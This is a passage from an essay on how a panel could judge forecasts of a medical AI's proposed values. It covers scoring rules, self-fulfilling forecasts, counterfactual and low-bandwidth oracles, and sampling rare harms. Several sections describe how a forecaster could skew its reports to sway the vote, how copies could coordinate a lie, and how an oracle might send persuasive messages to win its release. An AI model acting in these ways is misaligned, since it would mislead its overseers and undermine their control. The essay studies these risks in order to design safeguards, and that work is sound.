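The ministry could hold real lotteries over small, reversible decisions, such as which of two appointment systems a clinic tries for a month. This would give the forecaster practice at conditional questions, with an incentive to answer honestly. But if the forecaster were clever enough to notice that the vote on the AI's values involves no lottery, it would have no such incentive there, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the habit of honesty to carry over.

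### Giving the forecaster a stake in success

The ministry can get an honest recommendation without a lottery. Suppose it gives the forecaster one point if the adopted values succeed, then subtracts the Brier penalty. An honest forecaster scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average if the panel adopts A, and only 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 if it adopts B. In general, if the adopted option has probability q of success, the average score is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the forecaster does best when the panel adopts the better option. Misreporting that option's chances lowers the forecaster's average score. But the forecaster has no reason to be accurate about B, as long as it puts B below A.

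Othman and Sandholm called rules with these properties quasi-strictly proper. A symmetric rule, which scores success and failure in the same way, can't have these properties if the panel always follows the highest forecast. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) restates this limit as one that still holds.

This arrangement works well with two outcomes because the chance of success then describes the whole forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer study cases with more outcomes, where the decision-maker always follows the expert's recommendation. They prove that she can strictly reward the expert for recommending the best action and for honestly stating its expected utility, which is how good its results would be for her on average. She can't strictly reward honesty about any other result of the action without weakening the expert's incentive to recommend the best one. For example, if the ministry also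 paid for an accurate forecast of hospital closures, the forecaster would have a reason to recommend whichever values made closures easy to predict.

This seriously limits previews, which consist mostly of such details. The panel could reward the forecaster for honestly recommending the values and rating their overall worth at 70, but it would have to take the predictions about rural hospitals on trust.

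Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every payment scheme of this kind is equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Each share might pay, for example, one pound per unit of utility. If the price rises with each share bought, the expert keeps buying until the next share costs more than he expects it to pay, so the number he buys reveals how well he expects the project to go.

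With several experts, the same results mean that in general nobody may profit from the project's failure. For example, a critic whom the ministry pays if the adopted values turn out badly would gain by getting the panel to adopt bad values. The ministry also can't pay experts according to how far their information changed its mind. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an exception in which one expert already knows the best action and nobody can overrule him. The ministry can then safely pay another expert by the Brier score for forecasting the result. This exception doesn't help a panel that wants the forecast to inform its vote.

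The ministry doesn't have to define utility in advance, since people could rate the result afterwards. But a forecaster with shares gains from anything that earns a high rating, which could include values that keep deaths out of the records. The shares also give it a stake in what happens to the world, and Karnofsky's case for tool AI depended on the AI having no such stake.

### Competition and early measurements

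*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition to avoid both the lottery and the shares. Two forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's. For each option, the judge uses the more favourable of the two forecasts, then adopts the option that looks best.

Suppose both forecasters know the true chances of A and B. If B is easier to predict, adopting it improves both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the panel to it. If one forecaster reports A as 5% while the other reports the honest 60%, the panel adopts A, and the one who lied expects to lose by 0.30. If both understate A's chances this way, either can report honestly instead and expect to win by the same amount. Exaggerating B's chances fails too, because the panel would adopt B and expose the exaggeration.

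The theorem covers equilibria, situations in which neither forecaster can do better by changing its own report. Two copies of the same AI might not compete if each could count on the other to tell the same lie. If both honestly make the same mistake, their scores are equal and neither has a reason to look for the error.

Another option is to score something that doesn't depend on the verdict. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts for forecasts of observable proxies for each action's consequences, which lets the decision-maker simply choose the best action. For the medical AI, the ministry could install each set of values in an isolated copy, give the copy a thousand old cases, and score the forecaster on how well it predicted the copy's decisions. It could test A and B this way and adopt neither. The forecaster would then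 have good incentives on the old cases, but not on anything they leave out, such as doctors resigning in protest.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even without a vote, publishing a forecast can change the result. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the AI reports a probability p, they suppose that the real probability becomes

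f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. This example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The AI could honestly announce any of them, although announcing 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and announcing 90% makes its collapse very likely.

A Brier penalty doesn't favour the safe forecast, because the expected penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The AI can lower its penalty further by announcing that a run is certain. By the formula, the real probability then rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest it can reach. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore false, and it would very probably ruin the bank.

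Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, where p = q. This follows from the formula for the expected penalty. At a fixed point, a slight change to the report hardly affects (p − q)², because the square of a small number is tiny. But the change also shifts the real probability q, which changes the unpredictability q(1 − q) by a larger amount. The forecaster can therefore nearly always improve its score by moving the report a little in the direction that makes the world more predictable. In the researchers' simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

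They found a partial remedy for yes-or-no questions. If there is a limit to how strongly forecasts influence events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. This is impossible for forecasts with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also covers yes-or-no questions and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

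Alternatively, developers could train the forecaster by repeatedly adjusting it to match the results that followed its last forecasts, without rewarding it for the effect those forecasts had. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this sort lead to fixed points or close to them. This makes the forecaster honest, but it might still settle on the 90% forecast for the bank.

A medical preview could work like the newspaper's forecast. If it shows rural hospitals closing in year seven, young doctors may avoid jobs there in year one, and the hospitals may close for lack of staff. A preview that shows the hospitals thriving might attract the doctors who keep them open. Either preview could be accurate, but the panel would see only one.

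### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

If reading a forecast causes the problem, a developer could score the forecaster only on forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They assume a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and some message would persuade people to release it.

After the oracle answers, a random event called an erasure occurs with a small probability. If it does, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real result, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives no reward, and its operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer. A persuasive message therefore earns the oracle nothing, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer. It maximizes its expected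 reward by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if its forecast was erased, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if people could read it. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a published forecast of 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for the erased forecasts but not for the published ones, because it had learned to predict the profits companies would make if nobody read its forecasts.

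This is a problem for ratification, because the panel wants to know what will happen if the AI adopts the candidate values. After an erasure, nobody sees the preview, so the panel can't ratify the values and the AI doesn't adopt them. The automatic system then has no result to compare with the oracle's answer. If the ministry instead asks how many patients will die over the next ten years, the oracle will correctly predict the deaths in a country where the AI never adopted the values, and the panel may mistake this for a preview of the new system.

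Armstrong and O'Rourke mention a similar problem with asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. A hospital can run a trial of a new drug, but the ministry would have to put a powerful AI's values into effect after an erasure, even though nobody had seen the preview. This is the same lottery as before, except that the country might now get values that no judge has examined.

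A counterfactual oracle could still help with questions whose answers don't depend on the vote, such as how many rural doctors will retire by 2030. It could also predict the report that experts would write if they spent a year studying the candidate values without the oracle's help. After an erasure, the experts would actually do the study, and nobody would have to adopt the values. The panel would learn what experts were likely to conclude about the values, but it still wouldn't have a prediction of their outcomes.

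The oracle's users also need to avoid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first may then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. In the comments on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested making the oracle assume that all future answers will go unread as well. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then describe a very improbable world, full of frustrated people who keep asking.

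Another reader asked whether an oracle might answer every question with the persuasive message, knowing that somebody would eventually read it. Armstrong answered that the design rewards the oracle only for the present question, so it gains nothing if someone reads the message later. The reader objected that this assumes the AI will cooperate. Armstrong's answer depends on training producing an AI that wants only the reward its designers defined, and the scoring rule can't ensure that.

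### An oracle with a short list of answers

People always read the answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, but it can only choose from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the strictest version, it can answer only yes or no. Its reward must depend on the current question alone, or it might spread a dangerous message over many harmless answers. Two oracles can also split a message between them, so two five-bit messages may be unsafe together even if each is safe alone, unless people can check and reward one answer before they ask for the other.

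The limit makes manipulation harder, just as the one-bit limit on the Last Judge makes meddling harder, but it doesn't remove the incentives in the A and B example. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. "Which of these values should we adopt?" may fail this test, because an answer can change which values the country adopts and therefore which result the oracle has to match.

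For the similar question of which research project to fund, they suggest that the user fund both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. A ministry could copy this by trying different values in two regions, but not if the values govern the whole world, because there would be no second region for comparison.

A short answer also gives the panel almost nothing to preview. A panel that receives only "yes" can't notice the closed hospitals, so it must either accept the answer on trust or ignore it.

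### A predictor without goals

All these schemes assume a forecaster that tries to raise its score. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build one that doesn't try to achieve anything. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that an agent combines intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. They suggest using it to assist researchers and as a guardrail on the behaviour of more agentic AI systems.

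*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea into a formal argument. Developers would train the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from correctly updating initial beliefs on all the evidence. The evidence consists of statements in ordinary language, each marked with its epistemic context, which is roughly whether it is an established fact or something somebody claimed. Developers would never reward the predictor based on what happens after people use its predictions.

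Such a predictor would have no reason to make option A look worse than it is, because its training would score its probabilities against the evidence and it would get no extra reward if the panel chose B.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, including one about how training proceeds, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause more than a chosen amount of harm when used behind guardrails. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that training doesn't directly reward such patterns and that they are rare among the networks training starts from, though it doesn't prove that they are rare.

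The flawed hospital records described earlier could teach a predictor that patients who stop coming back have recovered. It would then underestimate harm on many questions at once, even without having a goal, because training on those records would reward the error directly. Marking the context should help, because "the record lists her as recovered" is true even if she is still ill. But somebody has to mark the records, or the predictor has to learn from other evidence to doubt them.

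Having no goals also doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast the predictor gives. If forecasts of 10% and 90% would both turn out correct for the bank, the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone. The developers could ask for a forecast that assumes nobody will read it, but ratification then has the same problem as with Armstrong's oracle. The paper's guarantees concern only dangers that arise within the predictor, and people can still build it into a larger system that pursues goals.

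### Scores that arrive after the verdict

The medical panel votes now, but the ministry can't score a ten-year forecast for ten years. A reward that arrives so late can't correct the forecast the panel relied on. The adopted AI may also control the records used to score the forecast.

The ministry could score only the first year's results and assume the later years continue the same way. The forecaster would then have no reason to be accurate about year ten, and values that look good early and fail later would benefit most.

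Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers with one another, so they can begin before the outcome is known. Suppose the forecaster gives a 5% chance that most rural hospitals close and, in answer to another question, a 10% chance that they close and deaths rise. These answers can't both be right, because the second event can't happen without the first. If the forecaster were willing to bet at these odds, a trader could pay it 5p for a bet that pays £1 if the hospitals close, and sell it for 10p a bet that pays £1 if they close and deaths rise. The trader would gain at least 5p whatever happened, because if she had to pay £1 on the second bet, she would also collect £1 on the first.

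Conditional forecasts allow more checks of this kind. If the forecaster gives hospital closures a 5% chance, and gives a rise in deaths a 60% chance if hospitals close, it must give a 3% chance to both happening. Today's probability should also match the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to give next year. If that average is higher or lower, the forecaster should adjust today's probability to match it.

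Such checks can expose careless reasoning about events decades away. They are weaker against a forecaster that has worked out a 30% chance of closures but reports 5%. If it lowers the chance of ambulance delays, village burials and everything else to match, its answers will all agree. The ministry can make this harder by putting related questions to separate copies that can't see one another's answers. The copies will contradict each other if they invent their lies as they go along, but not if they all follow the same rule for lying.

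The ministry can also tie distant claims to nearer ones. If the forecaster predicts that the hospitals will stay open for ten years, it should be able to estimate how many nursing students must enrol this autumn for that to be possible. If the panel votes after the autumn, it can first count how many enrolled.

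## What sampled futures leave out

Even an honest forecaster can leave the judge with a false impression, because the judge has time to examine only a small part of the forecast. For the medical AI, the forecaster might simulate a million versions of the next ten years, each with millions of patients. The panel can watch perhaps twenty of these futures, and can follow only some of the people, places and years in each. It could therefore miss a harm that occurs only in futures it doesn't watch, or only to people it doesn't follow.

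### How many futures are enough

Suppose the forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, and the panel watches futures drawn at random. The chance that n futures are all free of the catastrophe is 0.99^n, which is 82% for 20 futures. The panel would have to watch 299 futures to have a 95% chance of seeing the catastrophe at least once.

| Chance of the event | Chance that 20 futures miss it | Chance that 100 futures miss it | Futures needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
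|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

If a preview shows 20 futures and none contains the catastrophe, the panel can say with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is below about 14%. At a 14% chance, only about one in twenty previews of that size would show no catastrophe. Dividing 3 by the number of clean futures gives a quick estimate of this limit, which is 15% for 20 futures and 1% for 300.

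A limit of 14% is not reassuring if the event is bad enough. Suppose 99% of futures are worth +1 to the country and 1% are worth −1,000. The average is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so a panel that went by the average would refuse approval. But 82% of 20-future previews show only +1, so they look exactly like previews of values that carry no risk. If the catastrophe turns up once, the average of the 20 futures is about −49. The average the panel sees is therefore always much better or much worse than the true one.

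If a panel starts out thinking a 1% risk and no risk are equally likely, then after 20 clean futures it should still think there is a 45% chance that the risk is 1%. It would need 293 clean futures to bring that chance below 5%.

Twelve panel members could share the work of watching 300 futures by taking 25 each. On average, three of these would contain the catastrophe, so at most a few members would have seen it, and they would have to convince the others. A Last Judge working alone would need about ten months to watch all 300 at one a day.

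### People, places and years

Suppose the AI mistreats 1% of patients in every future, perhaps by refusing to treat people with a certain rare illness. A panel that follows 50 randomly chosen patients through one future has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing none of the mistreated ones.

If the harm occurs in every future, each additional future gives the panel another 50 chances to find it. A harm that occurs in only some futures and affects only some people is much harder to find. If the mistreatment happens in 5% of futures, a panel that follows 50 patients in each of 20 futures, 1,000 in all, still misses it 67% of the time. Even if the panel followed every patient in those 20 futures, it would miss the harm 36% of the time, because none of the 20 would contain it.

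These figures assume that the patients come from all over the country. Following ten patients in each of five districts would be more convenient, but if the mistreatment is confined to one district in a hundred, the panel would miss it 95% of the time, however many patients it met in those five.

Sampling over time can also miss brief events. If hospitals run out of oxygen during one month of a ten-year future, a panel that sees 12 of the 120 months at random has a 90% chance of missing that month.

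A table of statistics with a line for "patients refused treatment" would show the 1%, because the forecaster can count every patient in every month. The panel would find harms that have no line in the table only by chance.

### Why more samples don't correct the forecaster

All these percentages describe draws from the forecaster's model. If the real chance of a catastrophe is 1% but the forecaster puts it at 0.1%, a million samples will only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1%. If the model can't generate a doctors' strike, no sample will include one. The 14% limit therefore applies only to the probability the forecaster assigns, and the panel has to allow separately for the forecaster being wrong.

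The calculation also assumes that the forecaster draws each future separately. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to doctors leaving the profession in large numbers once an AI is in charge. Twenty separate draws would miss this only 12% of the time. But if the forecaster settles the question once and uses that answer in all 20 futures, the preview misses it 90% of the time. The futures may differ in many other details, and the panel would have no way of seeing that they share an assumption.

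### When a language model writes the futures

A ministry could also have a language model write twenty scenarios and treat them as twenty samples. But the share of scenarios in which the rural hospitals close may not match the probability the model would give if asked. There is also evidence that language models tend to repeat themselves.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. The researchers warn that combining several models may add less variety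 than people expect, so a panel that adds a second forecaster may widen its preview less than it hopes.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much these figures show. Answers to the same request share a subject and a form, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but nobody has collected human answers for comparison.

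They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest used other images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the twelve subjects they tried, time produced some of the least varied metaphors.

Neither study tested forecasts, and a set of forecasts should vary little when the future is easy to predict. But the models compared time to a river in 80% of cases, and nothing about time makes that comparison right so often. The figure reflects how the models write, and a panel that watched twenty scenarios from such a model could easily mistake a common storyline for a likely future.

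Jiang and colleagues tried to widen the range with min-p, a word-picking method designed to increase variety. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues think min-p doesn't increase variety, and report that changing the prompt reliably does.

A wider range of futures is not necessarily more accurate. If the ministry asks for ten futures that are as different as possible, a doctors' strike may appear in one of them, but that doesn't mean a strike has a 10% chance of happening. The sampling formulas no longer apply, because the model chose the futures for variety. The ministry could still use the list to find possibilities, then ask the forecaster for the probability of each.

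### How people read a handful of outcomes

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people reasoning informally about how an AI will behave "visualize a single line of operation as typical" and leave out exceptional conditions. Watching several different futures could help correct this, but watching twenty that all go well would make it worse.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied what people do with small samples in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They offered 100 students choices between gambles for small sums. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one random result. They could press as often as they liked before making the choice that counted.

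In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. All 12 button-pressers who had seen the big loss less than 10% of the time gambled, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across six problems. The students who sampled acted as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities justified, while those who read descriptions acted as if rare outcomes mattered more than that.

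Part of the reason is that the students stopped early. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. Small samples make this the usual result. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, they should see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it three times or more.

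The order of the results also mattered. Results from the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for results from the first half. If panel members behave the same way, a disaster in the third of twenty futures will influence them less than one in the nineteenth.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) attribute this view to Fox and Hadar, but argue that people underweight rare events more than small samples can explain. A larger or better balanced preview would solve the problem if Fox and Hadar are right. But if Barron and Ursino are right, panel members might give too little weight even to a disaster that appears in proportion to its probability, and printing that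 probability next to the preview would help.

However, if the medical panel behaves like the students who read descriptions, it will treat a printed 1% as if it were larger and may refuse good values. This is probably the better mistake for a judge whose main task is to prevent catastrophes, unless the number of refusals is limited.

One clear advantage of samples is that they can be easier to understand than statistical charts. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) asked 288 people about imaginary measurements of chemicals in seawater. One group saw bars spanning 95% of the measurements. Another saw shapes that were wider where measurements were more common. The third watched an animation in which every frame showed one random measurement of each chemical.

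| Question | Average error with the animation | Average error with the two charts |
|---|---|---|
| How often is there more of chemical B than of chemical A? | 9 to 13 percentage points | 35 to 63 percentage points |
| How often is there more of B than of either A or C? | 14 percentage points | 36 to 37 percentage points |

In one of the tests, the amounts of A and B rose and fell together. An animation shows this because both amounts appear in each frame, but separate bars for A and B can't show it. A panel may likewise need to know whether hospital closures and ambulance shortages tend to happen together, because they could do far more damage together than apart.

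Viewers estimated the average of a widely varying quantity less accurately with the animation than with either chart. When the true chance of an event was 5% or 95%, the animation's viewers were off by an average of 14 percentage points, although viewers of the charts did worse. The median number of frames watched was 89, and 89 random frames have a 41% chance of never showing an event that has a 1% chance of happening. Hullman and colleagues found no sign that people who watched more frames answered more accurately.

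Each frame lasted 0.4 seconds, so 89 frames took about 36 seconds. To show a panel ten years of a health service at that speed, the ministry would have to reduce each future to a few numbers, which would leave out much of what the panel hoped to see.

### Percentiles and quotas

The forecaster can run far more futures than the panel can watch, so the ministry doesn't have to pick which ones to show at random. It could have the forecaster run a million futures, rank them from worst to best, and show the panel those at fixed points in the ranking. For example, the panel might see the futures at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, where the 5th percentile is the future that is better than only 5% of the others.

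In the example where 1% of futures are worth −1,000, the future at the 5th percentile is still worth +1. To show the disaster, the ministry would have to report a lower percentile or the average of the worst 1%, which is −1,000. A rarer disaster can still fall below the lowest percentile it reports.

A ranking also needs a score, and the score may leave out things the panel would care about. If the forecaster ranks futures with fewer preventable deaths higher, a future in which hospitals save extra lives by treating patients against their will could be near the top.

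Another method, stratified sampling, is to sort the futures into groups and show at least one from each, with the group's probability. The original medical forecast has three groups, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Ten random futures would miss the 5% group, in which rural hospitals close, about 60% of the time. A stratified preview always includes it. But if the panel watches one future from each group, the closures take up a third of what it sees, and members may remember the film better than the 5% figure.

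Quotas can also help within a single future. If the panel meets one patient from each of a hundred districts, it will find a district where the AI mistreats everyone. But district quotas help very little if the AI mistreats the 1% of patients who have a rare illness, and those patients are spread evenly across the country. The panel would need a quota for illnesses, and someone would have to think of that beforehand.

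### Searching for the worst case

The ministry could also have the forecaster search for the worst future it can find. The ReQueST experiments included a similar search for imagined behaviour that the reward model rated very badly. This search exposed a trap that ordinary behaviour never came near.

A search for a horrible future will nearly always find one, because almost any values permit one. The AI might install a faulty update on the first day of an epidemic, while a storm has cut the power. But the present health service could be just as unlucky. To compare the two, the panel needs the probability of each disaster and the worst case if it refuses approval.

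Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deliberate searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss likely ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too soon. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the panel knows how thorough it was.

### Estimating the chance of rare outcomes

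Ordinary sampling can't distinguish between very small probabilities. In a thousand runs, a one-in-a-million event and a one-in-a-trillion event will both almost certainly never appear. Importance sampling addresses this by drawing dangerous cases more often and then correcting for the oversampling. If p(x) is the normal probability of a case x and s(x) is its probability in the altered sample, each bad case counts as p(x)/s(x) instead of 1.

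For example, suppose that a severe epidemic occurs in one in a thousand futures and that the health service collapses only during epidemics. The ministry runs a thousand futures but puts an epidemic in half of them. Epidemics are now 500 times as common as they should be, so each collapse counts as 1/500. If 100 futures end in collapse, the estimated chance is (100/500)/1,000, or one in 5,000. At that rate, a thousand ordinary runs would have about an 82% chance of showing no collapse. But if collapses can also follow a cyberattack, which the ministry didn't make more common, the estimate will probably be too low.

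In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on three small language models. They tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular word or word fragment next, when that output occurs for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model on more than four billion inputs to learn the true figures, but gave each method only about 65,000 runs.

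Importance sampling was the most accurate method. A second kind of method does not need to find an input that produces the rare output. One version records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into about four billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare output. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false. This version was still more accurate than ordinary sampling.

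A forecaster that underestimates a 1% disaster by a factor of ten hardly suffers under the Brier score. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate r:

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1

If the true chance is 1%, an estimate of 0.1% has a penalty of 6.7, while an estimate of 10% has a penalty of only 1.4. But the tester must know the true probability to calculate the penalty. Testers can measure it for a small model by running the model four billion times, but they can't do the same for a country.

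The formula also breaks down when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that searches often find no example of the rarest outputs and so return zero, which a ministry could read as proof of safety. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero, and an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages, for instance by treating a chance of one in a million as six steps, each with a chance of one in ten. In their tests, also on small models, their estimator often did best when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A ministry looking for catastrophes might prefer to overestimate the risk.

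Jones and colleagues tested larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for more realistic dangers, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. They measured the probability that each test question would produce the harmful answer, even when the model usually refused, and then measured how the highest probability grew as they added questions.

The growth follows a pattern that they could extend. Write the highest probability as 10 to the power of −k. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then shrinks k by roughly the same proportion. If the highest probability is one in 10,000 among a hundred questions (k = 4) and one in 1,000 among a thousand (k = 3), then k shrinks by a quarter each time. Among 10,000 questions it would be 2.25, a probability of about 0.6%, and among 100,000 it would be about 1.7, or 2%. (The figures are invented.)

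The researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to be useful for a danger that may not have appeared in the test. The ministry could do the same with an isolated copy of the medical AI. It could measure how likely the AI is to refuse a patient without explanation on a thousand old cases, then extrapolate to a million.

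However, the method assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones, and Jones and colleagues tested it on sets at most a thousand times larger than the original. Patients and doctors would adapt to an AI in charge of the hospitals, so its cases might look very different after a few years.

### What counts as a bad outcome

All these estimates start with a definition of the event. Jones and colleagues, for example, often checked for a telling word such as "bleach". A ministry has to say what "something terrible" includes before it can estimate the probability, rank futures, sort them into groups or search for the worst.

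Wu and Hilton suggest that the definition can be another language model's answer to a question, such as whether a program contains any bugs. A language model could likewise check the forecaster's million futures for anything the panel would object to. The ministry would no longer need a complete list of harms, but the language model would have to identify what people object to, and Grace doubts that an AI will be able to do this in the cases where the panel most needs help.

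Randomly drawn futures can reveal harms that nobody has defined in advance, because a panel member may recognise a harm that had never occurred to her. She might notice, for example, that the AI sends a man home untreated without telling him why. The ministry could then define that event and have the forecaster count it across all million futures, or estimate its probability if it is too rare to count. This works for harms common enough to appear in the few futures the panel watches. Both the random preview and the search would probably miss a rare harm that nobody has thought of.

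## How vivid description sways the judge

Suppose most rural hospitals close in one simulated future for the medical AI, and that this future was fairly drawn from an honest forecast. The ministry could present it as a row in a table or as a film about a farmer who dies in an ambulance. Even if both are accurate, the panel may vote differently depending on which it sees.

The film may make panel members think that closures are more likely, which is a mistake, because a film of one future contains no evidence about how often such futures occur. It may also make them think that closures are worse than they had supposed, which could be a correction if they had never pictured a two-hour ambulance journey with a dying man.

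### Why a detailed story seems more likely

A scenario with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of being right in all of them, yet it may still be the most likely single story. Changing any one detail lowers the chance to 2.7%. But the 1,023 alternative versions together have an 89% chance, so a forecaster asked for the most likely story could honestly give one that is very likely to be wrong in at least one detail.

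This favours stories of success. If the ten details are steps a plan needs, the plan fails 89% of the time, but it can fail in so many ways that no single story of failure is as likely as the story of success. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warn of this problem with scenarios in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, and their experiments show that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a plain one.

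In their best-known problem, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail makes the second answer sound more like Linda while making it less probable.

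The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement." In that group, 57% still rated the feminist version as more likely. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake when rating the original statements.

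Medical expertise didn't prevent the error either. When 103 doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% rated a rare symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom. For example, they thought a woman with a blood clot in her lung was more likely to have both shortness of breath and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis.

The experiment most like a preview took place at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group of attendees, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could compare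 them and notice the contradiction. A panel that sees only the detailed version of a future couldn't make that comparison either.

The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman found that a plausible cause does most to make a story believable when people would not have thought of it themselves. A narrator who wanted the panel's approval could therefore give a reason for every success and leave the failures unexplained. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life.

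Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict the team would reach a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference in either experiment.

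Carroll's explanation is that people treat an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily. Imagining an outcome can also affect whether people agree to it. In another experiment, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

### Showing people an illness before they decide

The closest tested case of previewing an outcome before consenting to it comes from medicine, where patients sometimes have to choose treatment in advance for an illness they have never experienced. *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2009) studied 200 people aged 65 or over at Boston-area clinics. All of them heard a description of advanced dementia, an incurable condition in which people can no longer communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. A randomly chosen group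 then watched a two-minute video of a woman with the disease. She does not respond when people talk to her, and others push her wheelchair and feed her pureed food.

The participants then chose which of three kinds of care they would want if they had advanced dementia. Life-prolonging care included resuscitation and a ventilator. Limited care included hospital treatment and antibiotics, but no resuscitation. Comfort care aimed only to relieve symptoms.

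| | Description only (106 people) | Description and video (94 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort care | 64% | 86% |
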